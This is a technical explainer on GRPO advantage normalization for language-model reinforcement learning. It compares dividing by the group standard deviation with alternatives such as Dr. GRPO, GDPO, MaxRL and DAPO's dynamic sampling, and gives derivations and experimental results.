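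1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $G$ responses to each from the current policy. DeepSeek used 64 per question.
2. Score every response, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for each prompt.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the prompt's rewards, and turn each reward into the advantage
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}.$$
4. Give every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$.
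5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty, which enters the loss as a separate term and so does not affect the advantages.

DeepSeek's original formula omits the small constant $\varepsilon$, but later papers such as *AgentMath* (2025) include it. With $\varepsilon$ included, every advantage in a silent group is zero.

*DeepSeekMath* presents the group mean as a baseline that takes less compute than PPO's value network and suits reward models trained on comparisons. Its description of the algorithm gives no separate reason for dividing by the standard deviation. After training, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark, but these gains come from the whole procedure and do not isolate the effect of the division.

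DeepSeek also describes a version for reward models that score each step of a solution. This version standardizes all the step rewards in a group together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the standardized rewards from its own step onward. As with whitened token rewards, the mean is then no longer a pure baseline, because the total amount subtracted depends on how many steps the policy writes.

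Researchers were already standardizing rewards for each prompt before GRPO. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) did so for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, DDPO, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each prompt's rewards and uses them to standardize new ones. They compare this to a value-function baseline, which explains subtracting the mean but not dividing by the standard deviation. Running statistics were practical because they trained on at most 398 prompts and generated 256 images per iteration, so each prompt came up often. DeepSeek had about 144,000 questions, so a running record for each would usually have been out of date.

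### What the division does to the advantages

Subtracting the group mean already cancels any per-prompt offset. Dividing by $\sigma$ also makes the advantages independent of the rewards' scale. Multiplying every reward for a prompt by a positive number $a$ multiplies both $r_i - \mu$ and $\sigma$ by $a$, so the advantage is unchanged apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$.

The division also fixes the sum of the squared advantages in each group whose rewards are not all equal. The sum is $G$, or $G-1$ if the code computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, contrasts this with dividing by the batch standard deviation, which makes each group's sum proportional to the variance of its rewards.

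No single advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. Suppose one reward lies a distance $d$ from the group mean. The other $G-1$ deviations must then add up to $-d$, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal. The sum of all squared deviations, which is $G\sigma^2$ by definition, is therefore at least

$$d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,d^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{|d|}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

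An advantage can't exceed 2.65 with eight responses or 7.94 with 64, so a faulty score 100 points above the rest can't produce an advantage of 100. It also has no effect on other prompts, whereas with batch statistics it shrinks every advantage in the batch. Within its own group, however, it shrinks the differences between the other responses' advantages. With eight responses, it raises $\sigma$ to about 33, so a gap of 2 points between two ordinary responses becomes a gap of 0.06 between their advantages.

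With 0/1 rewards, an advantage reaches the limit when only one response in the group is correct or only one is wrong. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantages for a group with $k$ correct responses as $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for the correct ones and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for the wrong ones. For eight responses:

| Correct responses | Correct, mean only | Wrong, mean only | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO |
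|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.13 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.13 | −0.88 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The division multiplies the advantages by 2 when half of the responses are correct and by 3 when only one is. It therefore changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others, which changes the training objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the resulting objective.

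With $G = 2$, the two rewards are equally far from their mean, and the standard deviation equals that distance. The better response therefore always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores are 7 and 5 or 7 and 6.99. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the result depends only on the sign of $r_1 - r_2$.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can change which responses the policy learns to prefer, even on a single prompt. Suppose a policy chooses between a safe approach that always scores 1 and a risky one that scores 10 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise. The risky approach has the higher average, 3 points, but loses 70% of comparisons with the safe one. With two responses per prompt, GRPO pushes the policy toward the safe approach, while subtracting only the mean pushes it toward the risky one. In large groups, $\sigma$ is nearly the same every time the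 prompt comes up, so the division changes only the size of the prompt's update, and the policy again moves toward the approach with the higher average. With 0/1 rewards, the approach with the higher average on a prompt also wins more comparisons, because both mean a higher success rate.

The division can also change the outcome when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studies a bonus for diverse answers that keeps the trained policy giving probability to more than one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation changed the predicted final probabilities by up to 0.19, and the 9-billion-parameter models trained with four and eight responses per prompt ended within 0.01 of the predictions. The paper therefore leaves out the division.

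### Two tasks with different scales

Invariance to units is useful when one training run mixes tasks with different scoring systems. Suppose a batch contains four translations for one prompt, scored 8, 7, 5 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and four summaries for another, scored 80, 70, 50 and 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation is 1.58 for the translations and 15.8 for the summaries. The whole batch has a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 29.2.

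| Task | Reward | Standardized over the batch | Group mean subtracted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | −0.85 | +2 | +1.26 |
| Translation | 7 | −0.89 | +1 | +0.63 |
| Translation | 5 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Translation | 4 | −0.99 | −2 | −1.26 |
| Summary | 80 | +1.61 | +20 | +1.26 |
| Summary | 70 | +1.27 | +10 | +0.63 |
| Summary | 50 | +0.58 | −10 | −0.63 |
| Summary | 40 | +0.24 | −20 | −1.26 |

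Batch standardization gives even the best translation a negative advantage. Subtracting the group mean corrects the signs, but the summaries' advantages are ten times as large, so they account for 99% of the squared advantages. The two-step variant of REINFORCE++ divides these advantages by the same batch standard deviation, so the tenfold ratio remains. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each prompt's group, so both prompts count equally.

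However, the calculation is the same when the spread is small because the responses really are similar in quality. If the four summaries scored 62, 61, 59 and 58 on a 100-point scale, they would be almost equally good, but their advantages would again be ±1.26 and ±0.63. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* makes the same point about rewards that change in small fixed steps. If seven of eight responses tie and the eighth is one step better, the eighth gets the same advantage as the only correct answer among seven wrong ones. The constant $\varepsilon$ helps only if it is comparable to $\sigma$, and values chosen just to prevent division by zero are far too small.

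If tasks differ only in the units of their scores, one fixed divisor per task is enough. Dividing all translation scores by 10 and all summary scores by 100 would put the two tasks on the same scale. Within each task, prompts whose responses differ more in score would still count for more.

### The argument from curvature

A more general argument for the division, from Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, is that it acts as an adaptive step size, with longer steps on prompts where long steps are safe. The gradient is the slope of the success rate at the current parameters, and the curvature measures how quickly that slope changes. Where the slope changes quickly, a long step can overshoot. If the curvature is at most $L$, a standard safe step size is $1/L$.

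In the toy model from the first section, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a reward of 1 for response A and 0 for B gives an expected reward of $p$. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the reward. Its curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is never larger in size than that variance. Both slope and curvature are close to zero when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

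Ge and colleagues prove a similar bound for many possible responses. If $J_i$ is the success rate on question $i$, with current value $p_i$, then

$$\lVert \nabla^2 J_i(\theta) \rVert \le 4X^2\, p_i(1-p_i),$$

where the left side is the largest curvature in any direction and $X$ measures the size of the features that the policy uses to represent responses.

This bound is proportional to the variance, so by itself it would suggest dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ rather than by $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. But the success rate changes during a step, and the curvature can grow with it. A second lemma therefore covers all parameters within a distance of $\sigma_i/X$ from the current ones, where the curvature is at most

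$$\tfrac{5}{2}\,X^2\,\sigma_i.$$

A step size of $2/(5X^2\sigma_i)$ matches this bound and keeps the update inside that neighborhood. Using this step size is the same as dividing by $\sigma_i$, as GRPO does, with a learning rate of $2/(5X^2)$.

Ge and colleagues then compare two algorithms that pick one of $n$ questions at random at each step and follow its exact gradient. The first uses a fixed step size of $1/X^2$, and the second divides by $\sigma_i$. The expected improvement on question $i$ in one step is at least

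$$\frac{\lVert \nabla J_i \rVert^2}{2nX^2} \ \text{ without the division,} \qquad \frac{\lVert \nabla J_i \rVert^2}{5nX^2\sigma_i} \ \text{ with it.}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives a stronger guarantee when $\sigma_i$ is below 0.4, which happens when the success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The guarantee is a third stronger at a success rate of 10% and four times as strong at 1%, but a fifth weaker at 50%.

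Over a whole training run, both algorithms come with an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient they reach. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ multiplies that bound by

$$C = \tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{the average of } \sigma_i \text{ over questions and steps},$$

so it improves the bound if $C$ is below 1. In runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues measured final values of $C$ between 0.28 and 0.47. They caution that this is not enough for a visible benefit, because $C$ was already below 1 early in training, when all the methods performed alike.

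A better bound does not prove faster learning, since actual progress can be far from either bound. The quantity in the bound is also ambiguous, because a question's gradient is close to zero both when the policy has mastered the question and when it has almost no chance of solving it.

The proof assumes that each question has exactly one correct response, although a language model can write the same correct answer in many ways. This is the least troublesome assumption, because the same steps give the same bounds for any number of correct responses if $p_i$ is their total probability. The restriction to 0/1 rewards is more serious because it excludes reward-model scores.

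The policy in the proof is log-linear. Each possible response has a fixed list of features, and its probability is proportional to $e^{x \cdot \theta}$, where $x$ is that list. In a real language model, training changes the features too. The constant $X$ may also be enormous when there are very many possible responses, which makes the theorem's step sizes useless in practice, but $X$ is the same for both algorithms and cancels in the comparison. To test the idea on a real model, Ge and colleagues estimated curvature from the gradients of log-probabilities. The estimate had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same point in training, and almost none when they took the two measurements at different points. This supports a fairly loose link between variance and curvature, but the estimate is only a stand-in for the curvature in the lemma.

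The most restrictive assumption is that the features of different questions are orthogonal, so that training on one question leaves the success rates on all others unchanged. In a sample of 1,000 pairs of grade-school mathematics questions, the model's internal representations had an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.088. The gradients of different questions were also nearly orthogonal at first, but they overlapped more as training went on, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 in their cosine similarities. In a batch of 64 questions with gradients of equal size, 63 independent overlaps of this typical size would together affect a question about as much as its own gradient does, even if positive and negative overlaps were equally common.

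Orthogonality also rules out competition between questions, and this competition is the main reason to worry about prompt weights. The theorem therefore can't show which weights are best when questions compete.

Ge and colleagues therefore propose a variant, IS-GRPO, whose convergence guarantee doesn't require the orthogonality assumption that the theorem for GRPO depends on. IS-GRPO chooses questions with probability proportional to $\sigma_i$ and divides their gradients by $\sigma_i$. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of the ordinary average success rate.

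The theory also assumes exact gradients and exactly known standard deviations. Its step size for a question with a 1% success rate is five times as large as for one with a 50% success rate. With eight sampled responses, the estimated $\sigma$ of a group that contains both successes and failures lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so GRPO can scale one such group at most 1.5 times as much as another. Most groups for the 1% question contain only failures and produce no update. GRPO with small groups is therefore a much weaker version of the adaptive step size in the theorem.

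### Adding several rewards before dividing

Many training runs combine several rewards, for example for a correct answer, the right format and a short response. The usual approach is to add them up and apply GRPO to the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this can erase differences between groups. Suppose there are two 0/1 rewards and two responses per prompt. If the totals are 2 and 0, the better response gets an advantage of +1. It gets the same advantage if the totals are 1 and 0, even though it satisfies only one criterion. The same collapse to ±1 occurs with a single reward. Subtracting only the mean avoids it, giving advantages of ±1 in the first case and ±0.5 in the second.

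Summing the rewards also causes problems when there are more than two responses. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two of them: the reward with the largest scale can dominate the shared standard deviation, and conflicting rewards can make it very small, which amplifies noise. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0.02, 1 and 1 for brevity, so their totals are 1, 1.02, 1 and 1. GRPO turns this difference of 0.02 into an advantage of +1.73 for the second response and −0.58 for each of the others.

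GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $k$ runs over the rewards and $w_k$ is the weight of each. In the correctness and brevity example with equal weights, the advantages are about −0.02, +0.02, 0 and 0, so the near tie remains a near tie. A final step standardizes these sums over the batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Without that step, some training runs failed to converge.

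Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and treat a larger number as a more precise training signal. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO applied to a weighted sum gives two responses with the same total the same advantage, while normalizing each reward separately generally gives them different ones. But if the designer wants to maximize the weighted sum, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is also wrong. They state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages to three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The second reward is always one minus the first, so the standardized values cancel and every advantage is zero.

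Separate normalization changes how much each reward counts. Suppose that eight of 16 responses are correct, and only one, a correct one, exceeds a length limit. Each response gets one point for correctness and one for staying within the limit:

| Response | Number | Rewards added first | Rewards standardized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
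| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

When the rewards are added before normalization, wrong answers and overlong ones receive the same penalty. GDPO penalizes exceeding the length limit about twice as much as being wrong, because few answers in this group exceed the limit and $\sigma_k$ for the length reward is therefore small.

This may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found in mathematics. They trained three models on about 40,000 problems with these two rewards, a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 responses per problem. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy and the share of responses over the limit were:

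| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% too long | 29.4%, 6.5% too long |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% too long | 56.9%, 0.1% too long |

Both methods made responses shorter but less accurate on this test, and GDPO lost less accuracy. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was higher in only ten, lower in four and tied in one. The consistent improvement in length control is expected, because GDPO gives more weight to rare violations. The higher accuracy needs another explanation, such as less interference between the two rewards. With GRPO, the smallest model's correctness reward began to decline after about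 400 steps.

Changing the reward had a larger effect than changing the normalization. When Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although 12.3% of responses then exceeded the limit. With the same reward, GRPO reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit.

In a second experiment, models learned to call external software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model are averages over five training runs:

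| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. A likely reason is that the two rewards have different scales. When responses differ only in format, GRPO's division enlarges that difference to the usual size, while subtracting the mean leaves it small next to differences in correctness. Liu and colleagues did not test the simplest remedy, putting both rewards on the same scale before adding them, so the result doesn't show that the rewards need a separate standard deviation for every prompt. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

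With two rewards, GDPO raised the share of passed test cases by 1.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO on four programming benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but it produced fewer overlong responses and fewer programs with errors.

*LightningRL* (2026) later adopted separate normalization to train language models that generate several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for speed. It reports that far fewer pairs of responses in a group had nearly equal advantages. This shows that the method separates responses, but not that it ranks them better. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different correction, based on the correlations between rewards. Combining it with GDPO only multiplies all advantages in a batch by a common factor, and the paper does not claim a general benefit from using both.

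## Does dividing by the spread favor the wrong prompts?

Even with a single 0/1 reward, dividing by the group standard deviation changes how much each question counts in training. If the policy gets a question almost always right or almost always wrong, the question's rewards have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives the question a high weight. Liu and colleagues called this a question-level difficulty bias and criticized GRPO for it when they introduced Dr. GRPO, which avoids the bias by leaving out the division. Standardizing over the batch doesn't cause it either.

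### The update from one group

For 0/1 rewards, a short calculation shows exactly what the division does. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses to a question are right, with $0 < k < G$. The mean reward is $\mu = k/G$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Let $\bar g_+$ be the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the right responses and $\bar g_-$ its mean over the wrong ones. GRPO gives right responses the advantage $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and wrong ones $-\mu/\sigma$. A fraction $\mu$ of the group is right and a fraction $1-\mu$ is wrong, so the average over the group is

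$$\mu\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar g_+ - (1-\mu)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar g_- = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-) = \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-).$$

Without the division, the same steps give $\sigma^2(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) uses both formulas, and Bay and Yearick call the GRPO formula the group-standard-deviation identity. This identity holds for any group size, but only for the first step on fresh responses, and it leaves out the KL penalty and any division by response length.

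The difference $\bar g_+ - \bar g_-$, the contrast between right and wrong responses, sets the direction of the update. For eight responses, its multiplier is:

| Right responses | With division, $\sigma$ | Without division, $\sigma^2$ | Enlargement by the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 times |
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 times |
| 7 of 8 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 times |

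The table shows that, if the contrast is equally large, an evenly split group gets the largest update with or without division by the spread. Dividing therefore doesn't make GRPO learn most from lopsided groups. It only narrows the evenly split group's lead over a group with one right response, from 2.3 times to 1.5 times.

Other researchers use the term "difficulty bias" for the opposite complaint. *DisCO* (2025) objects that GRPO multiplies the contrast between correct and incorrect answers by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, and so gives little weight to very hard and very easy questions. *MCPO* (2026) describes GRPO the same way. Both descriptions are correct, because *DisCO* looks at the multiplier of the contrast, while Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with an update that follows the average success rate.

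Giving every question's contrast the same multiplier would require dividing by the variance $\sigma^2$, which is more normalization than GRPO uses. Dr. GRPO instead removes GRPO's division by $\sigma$. By *DisCO*'s own measure, this increases the imbalance, although the paper suggests that Dr. GRPO lessens it. A question with a 10% success rate has 60% of the multiplier of one with a 50% success rate when the division is used, and 36% when it is removed.

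### From the success rate to its arcsine

To find out what GRPO maximizes, the contrast has to be expressed through the success rate. The mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over all possible right responses is $\nabla_\theta p / p$, and over all wrong ones it is $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. In a large group, the contrast is therefore close to

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} + \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}.$$

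Multiplying by $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ gives $\nabla_\theta p$, so without the division the update follows the plain success rate. Multiplying by $\sigma$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

The last step is easiest to check by writing $p = \sin^2\varphi$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\varphi$ is $2\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which equals $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A function of $p$ with slope $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ therefore rises by 2 for each unit of $\varphi$, so it equals $2\varphi = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ up to a constant. With large groups, GRPO thus maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over questions instead of the average of $p$.

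On this scale, raising a success rate from 1% to 11%, or from 89% to 99%, is worth 2.4 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. All three gains add the same amount to the average success rate.

Statisticians have long used the same transformation because it makes the sampling noise of a proportion nearly independent of the proportion. The variance of $2\arcsin\sqrt{k/G}$ is about $1/G$ whether the true success rate is 20% or 50%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out this connection but leave open whether the transformation makes training more stable.

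Real groups are too small for the limit to describe them well. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, derive the exact expected update for any group size. In terms of $\nabla_\theta p$, the weight of a question is

$$w_G(p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)},$$

where the expectation runs over the possible numbers of right responses, and groups without any disagreement count as $\sigma = 0$. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, this weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ instead of growing without limit. The formula gives:

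| Success rate | Mean only | GRPO, 8 responses | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 1 | 2.61 | 10.05 |
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

The relative weight of questions depends only on the ratios within a column. With eight responses, the most extreme questions count at most 1.4 times as much as those with a 50% success rate. With 64 responses, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, a question with a 1% success rate counts 3.4 times as much, and this ratio approaches five as the number of responses grows. The difficulty bias therefore grows with group size and is mild for small groups.

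Davis and Recht show that a larger constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator moves GRPO's objective back toward the plain success rate.

### Bias or choice?

The charge is technically correct, because GRPO's expected update is not the gradient of the average success rate. Whether that makes the objective bad depends on how it trades success on one question against success on another. Suppose one policy answers each of two questions correctly 60% of the time, and another answers one correctly 99% of the time and the other 19%. The average success rate is 60% for the even policy and 59% for the uneven one. The sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is 3.54 for the even policy and 3.84 for the uneven one, so with large groups GRPO's objective ranks the uneven policy higher despite its lower average.

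That preference is wrong if the aim is average accuracy on the training questions. The weights also seem to be a side effect, since *DeepSeekMath* gave no separate reason for the division. A designer who wants some questions to count more can give them an explicit weight or sample them more often.

The argument for dividing by the spread is that the plain average has no special justification either. The questions in a training set are rarely a random sample of what users will ask, so even equal weights reflect what the collectors happened to find. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function of the success rate over the success rate itself, but they don't think one choice is right for all purposes. They compare this to choosing between logistic loss and hinge loss in classification, where either can work better depending on the task.

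There are also reasons to weight hard questions more. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, argue that a model learns more from solving a question it usually fails than from solving an easy one again. They recommend an objective that is a concave function of the success rate, such as $\log p$ or $\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is steepest near zero. The adaptive-step-size argument of Ge and colleagues is a defense that doesn't depend on the objective.

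Extra weight on nearly solved questions is harder to justify. One argument for it is reliability, since going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten remaining errors, which may matter more to a user than a 0.9-point gain suggests. *DisCO* likewise argues that training should keep improving a question with a 90% success rate. But someone who wants to emphasize only hard questions can remove the extra weight on nearly solved ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a version of GRPO that multiplies each group's update by its share of wrong responses. In large groups, the weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 9.9 at a success rate of 1%, 1 at 50% and 0.1 at 99%. They find that the prioritized sampling in Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has effectively the same result.

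### Dividing by the mean instead

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the weights deliberately. Its method, MaxRL, subtracts the group mean and then divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\mu},$$

with no update if every response is wrong. A wrong response always gets −1. A right one gets +7 if it is the only right response among eight, +1 if four are right, and +0.14 if seven are. The multiplier of the contrast becomes $\sigma^2/\mu = 1-\mu$, or 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125 in these three cases. A group with a single success now gets the largest update.

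In large groups, the update approaches $\nabla_\theta p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$. This is the standard objective of supervised learning, which maximizes the log-probability of the correct label. The paper argues that it would also be the natural objective for tasks with right and wrong answers, and that people maximize $p$ only because they cannot compute $\log p$ directly. It relates the two through the series

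$$\log p = -\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^j}{j},$$

in which $(1-p)^j$ is the chance that $j$ attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives $p - 1$, which has the same gradient as the success rate. With $G$ responses, MaxRL follows the first $G-1$ terms exactly, and its weight is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}.$$

With eight responses, this weight equals 6.8 at a success rate of 1%, 5.2 at 10%, 2.0 at 50% and 1.0 at 99%. Unlike GRPO's weight, it keeps falling as the question gets easier. Sampling more responses per question here both reduces noise and brings the objective closer to $\log p$. In the earlier example, the sum of logarithms is −1.02 for the even policy and −1.67 for the uneven one, so the even policy scores clearly higher under this objective.

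Hard questions are still far from the limit. At a success rate of 1%, the full weight would be 100, and eight responses give 7% of it. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by dividing a fixed number of responses unevenly among the questions, with an adjustment so that a larger group doesn't itself add weight. They report that, with the same total number of responses, the trained models solved more maze and mathematics problems when allowed several attempts.

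The experiments with MaxRL itself support giving hard questions more weight, most clearly on small models. In a maze task with a million training mazes and a network of about 3 million parameters, MaxRL with four responses per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model trained with RLOO or GRPO reached its best accuracy after about ten passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook both after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

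On larger models, MaxRL mainly improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The experiments trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy with a single attempt. For large $k$, GRPO often did worse than the base model, while MaxRL did better than both in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker, MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same pass@k. The paper suggests that GRPO's extra weight on very easy questions may contribute to its decline. The comparison can't confirm this, because MaxRL also gives more weight to hard questions.

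Differences were much smaller in a shorter experiment. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps with four variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and division by the group mean. The variants' average accuracies over two seeds ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO, but it also drops length normalization, which could account for some of the difference. In the GSM8K experiment with MaxRL, the advantage appeared only late in training, so 80 steps may be too few to show it.

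### Silent groups and group size

None of these divisions helps with a silent group, whose rewards are all equal. If each response is right with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight responses, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is below 1% for a question with a 50% success rate, 43% at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 92% at 1% or 99%.

Hou's experiments show that groups with no correct answers can bring learning almost to a halt. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the OLMo model answered only 0.08% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, all eight answers in a group were wrong with probability 0.994, so a full run of 6,400 groups would have produced only about 40 that the model could learn from. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%.

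At that rate, 80% of groups should have contained both right and wrong answers, but only 44% to 72% did in the logged training batches that Hou reports. The formula gives 80% only if every question is equally hard. In a real dataset, the model nearly always fails some questions and nearly always solves others, so groups for those questions are often all wrong or all right. The average success rate therefore overestimates the share of mixed groups.

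Bay and Yearick estimated the rate for Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. For 215,608 of them, the dataset records how many of 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B were correct. Treating these proportions as the true success rates gives the following shares of silent groups:

| Responses per question | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

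Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded responses gave 43%, close to the formula's result. Bay and Yearick go too far in treating 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size because the model solved them either never or always in 64 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer in 64 attempts, and some of the unsolved problems would yield one in a larger sample. Xiong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of problems in one attempt but 81.3% in at least one of 256.

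Xiong and colleagues address this by sampling more responses for hard questions. A large weight on the gradient does not help when the group contains no correct answer, since the gradient is then zero. Reinforce-Ada uses earlier results to estimate each question's success rate $\hat p$ and samples a number of responses proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat p}$, within limits. It then multiplies the advantages by another $1/\sqrt{\hat p}$, so the two factors together approximate the weight $1/p$ of the log objective. Another version keeps sampling until it finds enough correct answers. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of responses.

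Bay and Yearick also calculate how large a group has to be for GRPO to come close to its arcsine objective. Expanding $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ around $\mu = p$ shows that a group delivers on average a fraction

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}$$

of the large-group update. To bring the shortfall below a fraction $\delta$, the group needs about $1/\big(8\,\delta\,p(1-p)\big)$ responses. The approximation is too optimistic at the extremes, where silent groups are common. By the exact formula, 95% of the large-group update requires 11 responses at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. A group of eight delivers 93%, 70% and 54%.

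These numbers favor large groups only if the goal is to optimize the arcsine objective. Without the division, a larger group reduces noise but doesn't change the weights. To anyone who considers the arcsine weights a bias, the shortfall in small groups is an advantage.

### Replacing silent groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's division but discards every group whose responses are all right or all wrong. It generates responses to more questions than the batch needs and continues until the batch is full, a procedure called dynamic sampling. *Where Groups Split* (2026) uses the same rule but caps the number of redraws. The rule is meant to reduce noise, because without it, fewer groups would contribute to each update as the policy improves and more questions have only right answers.

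In *DAPO*'s experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. It was the last of several techniques added in sequence, so the eight-point gain measures its effect when added to the others rather than to plain GRPO. Each update required generating more responses, but the paper reports that training still reached the same accuracy sooner, and notes that a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes.

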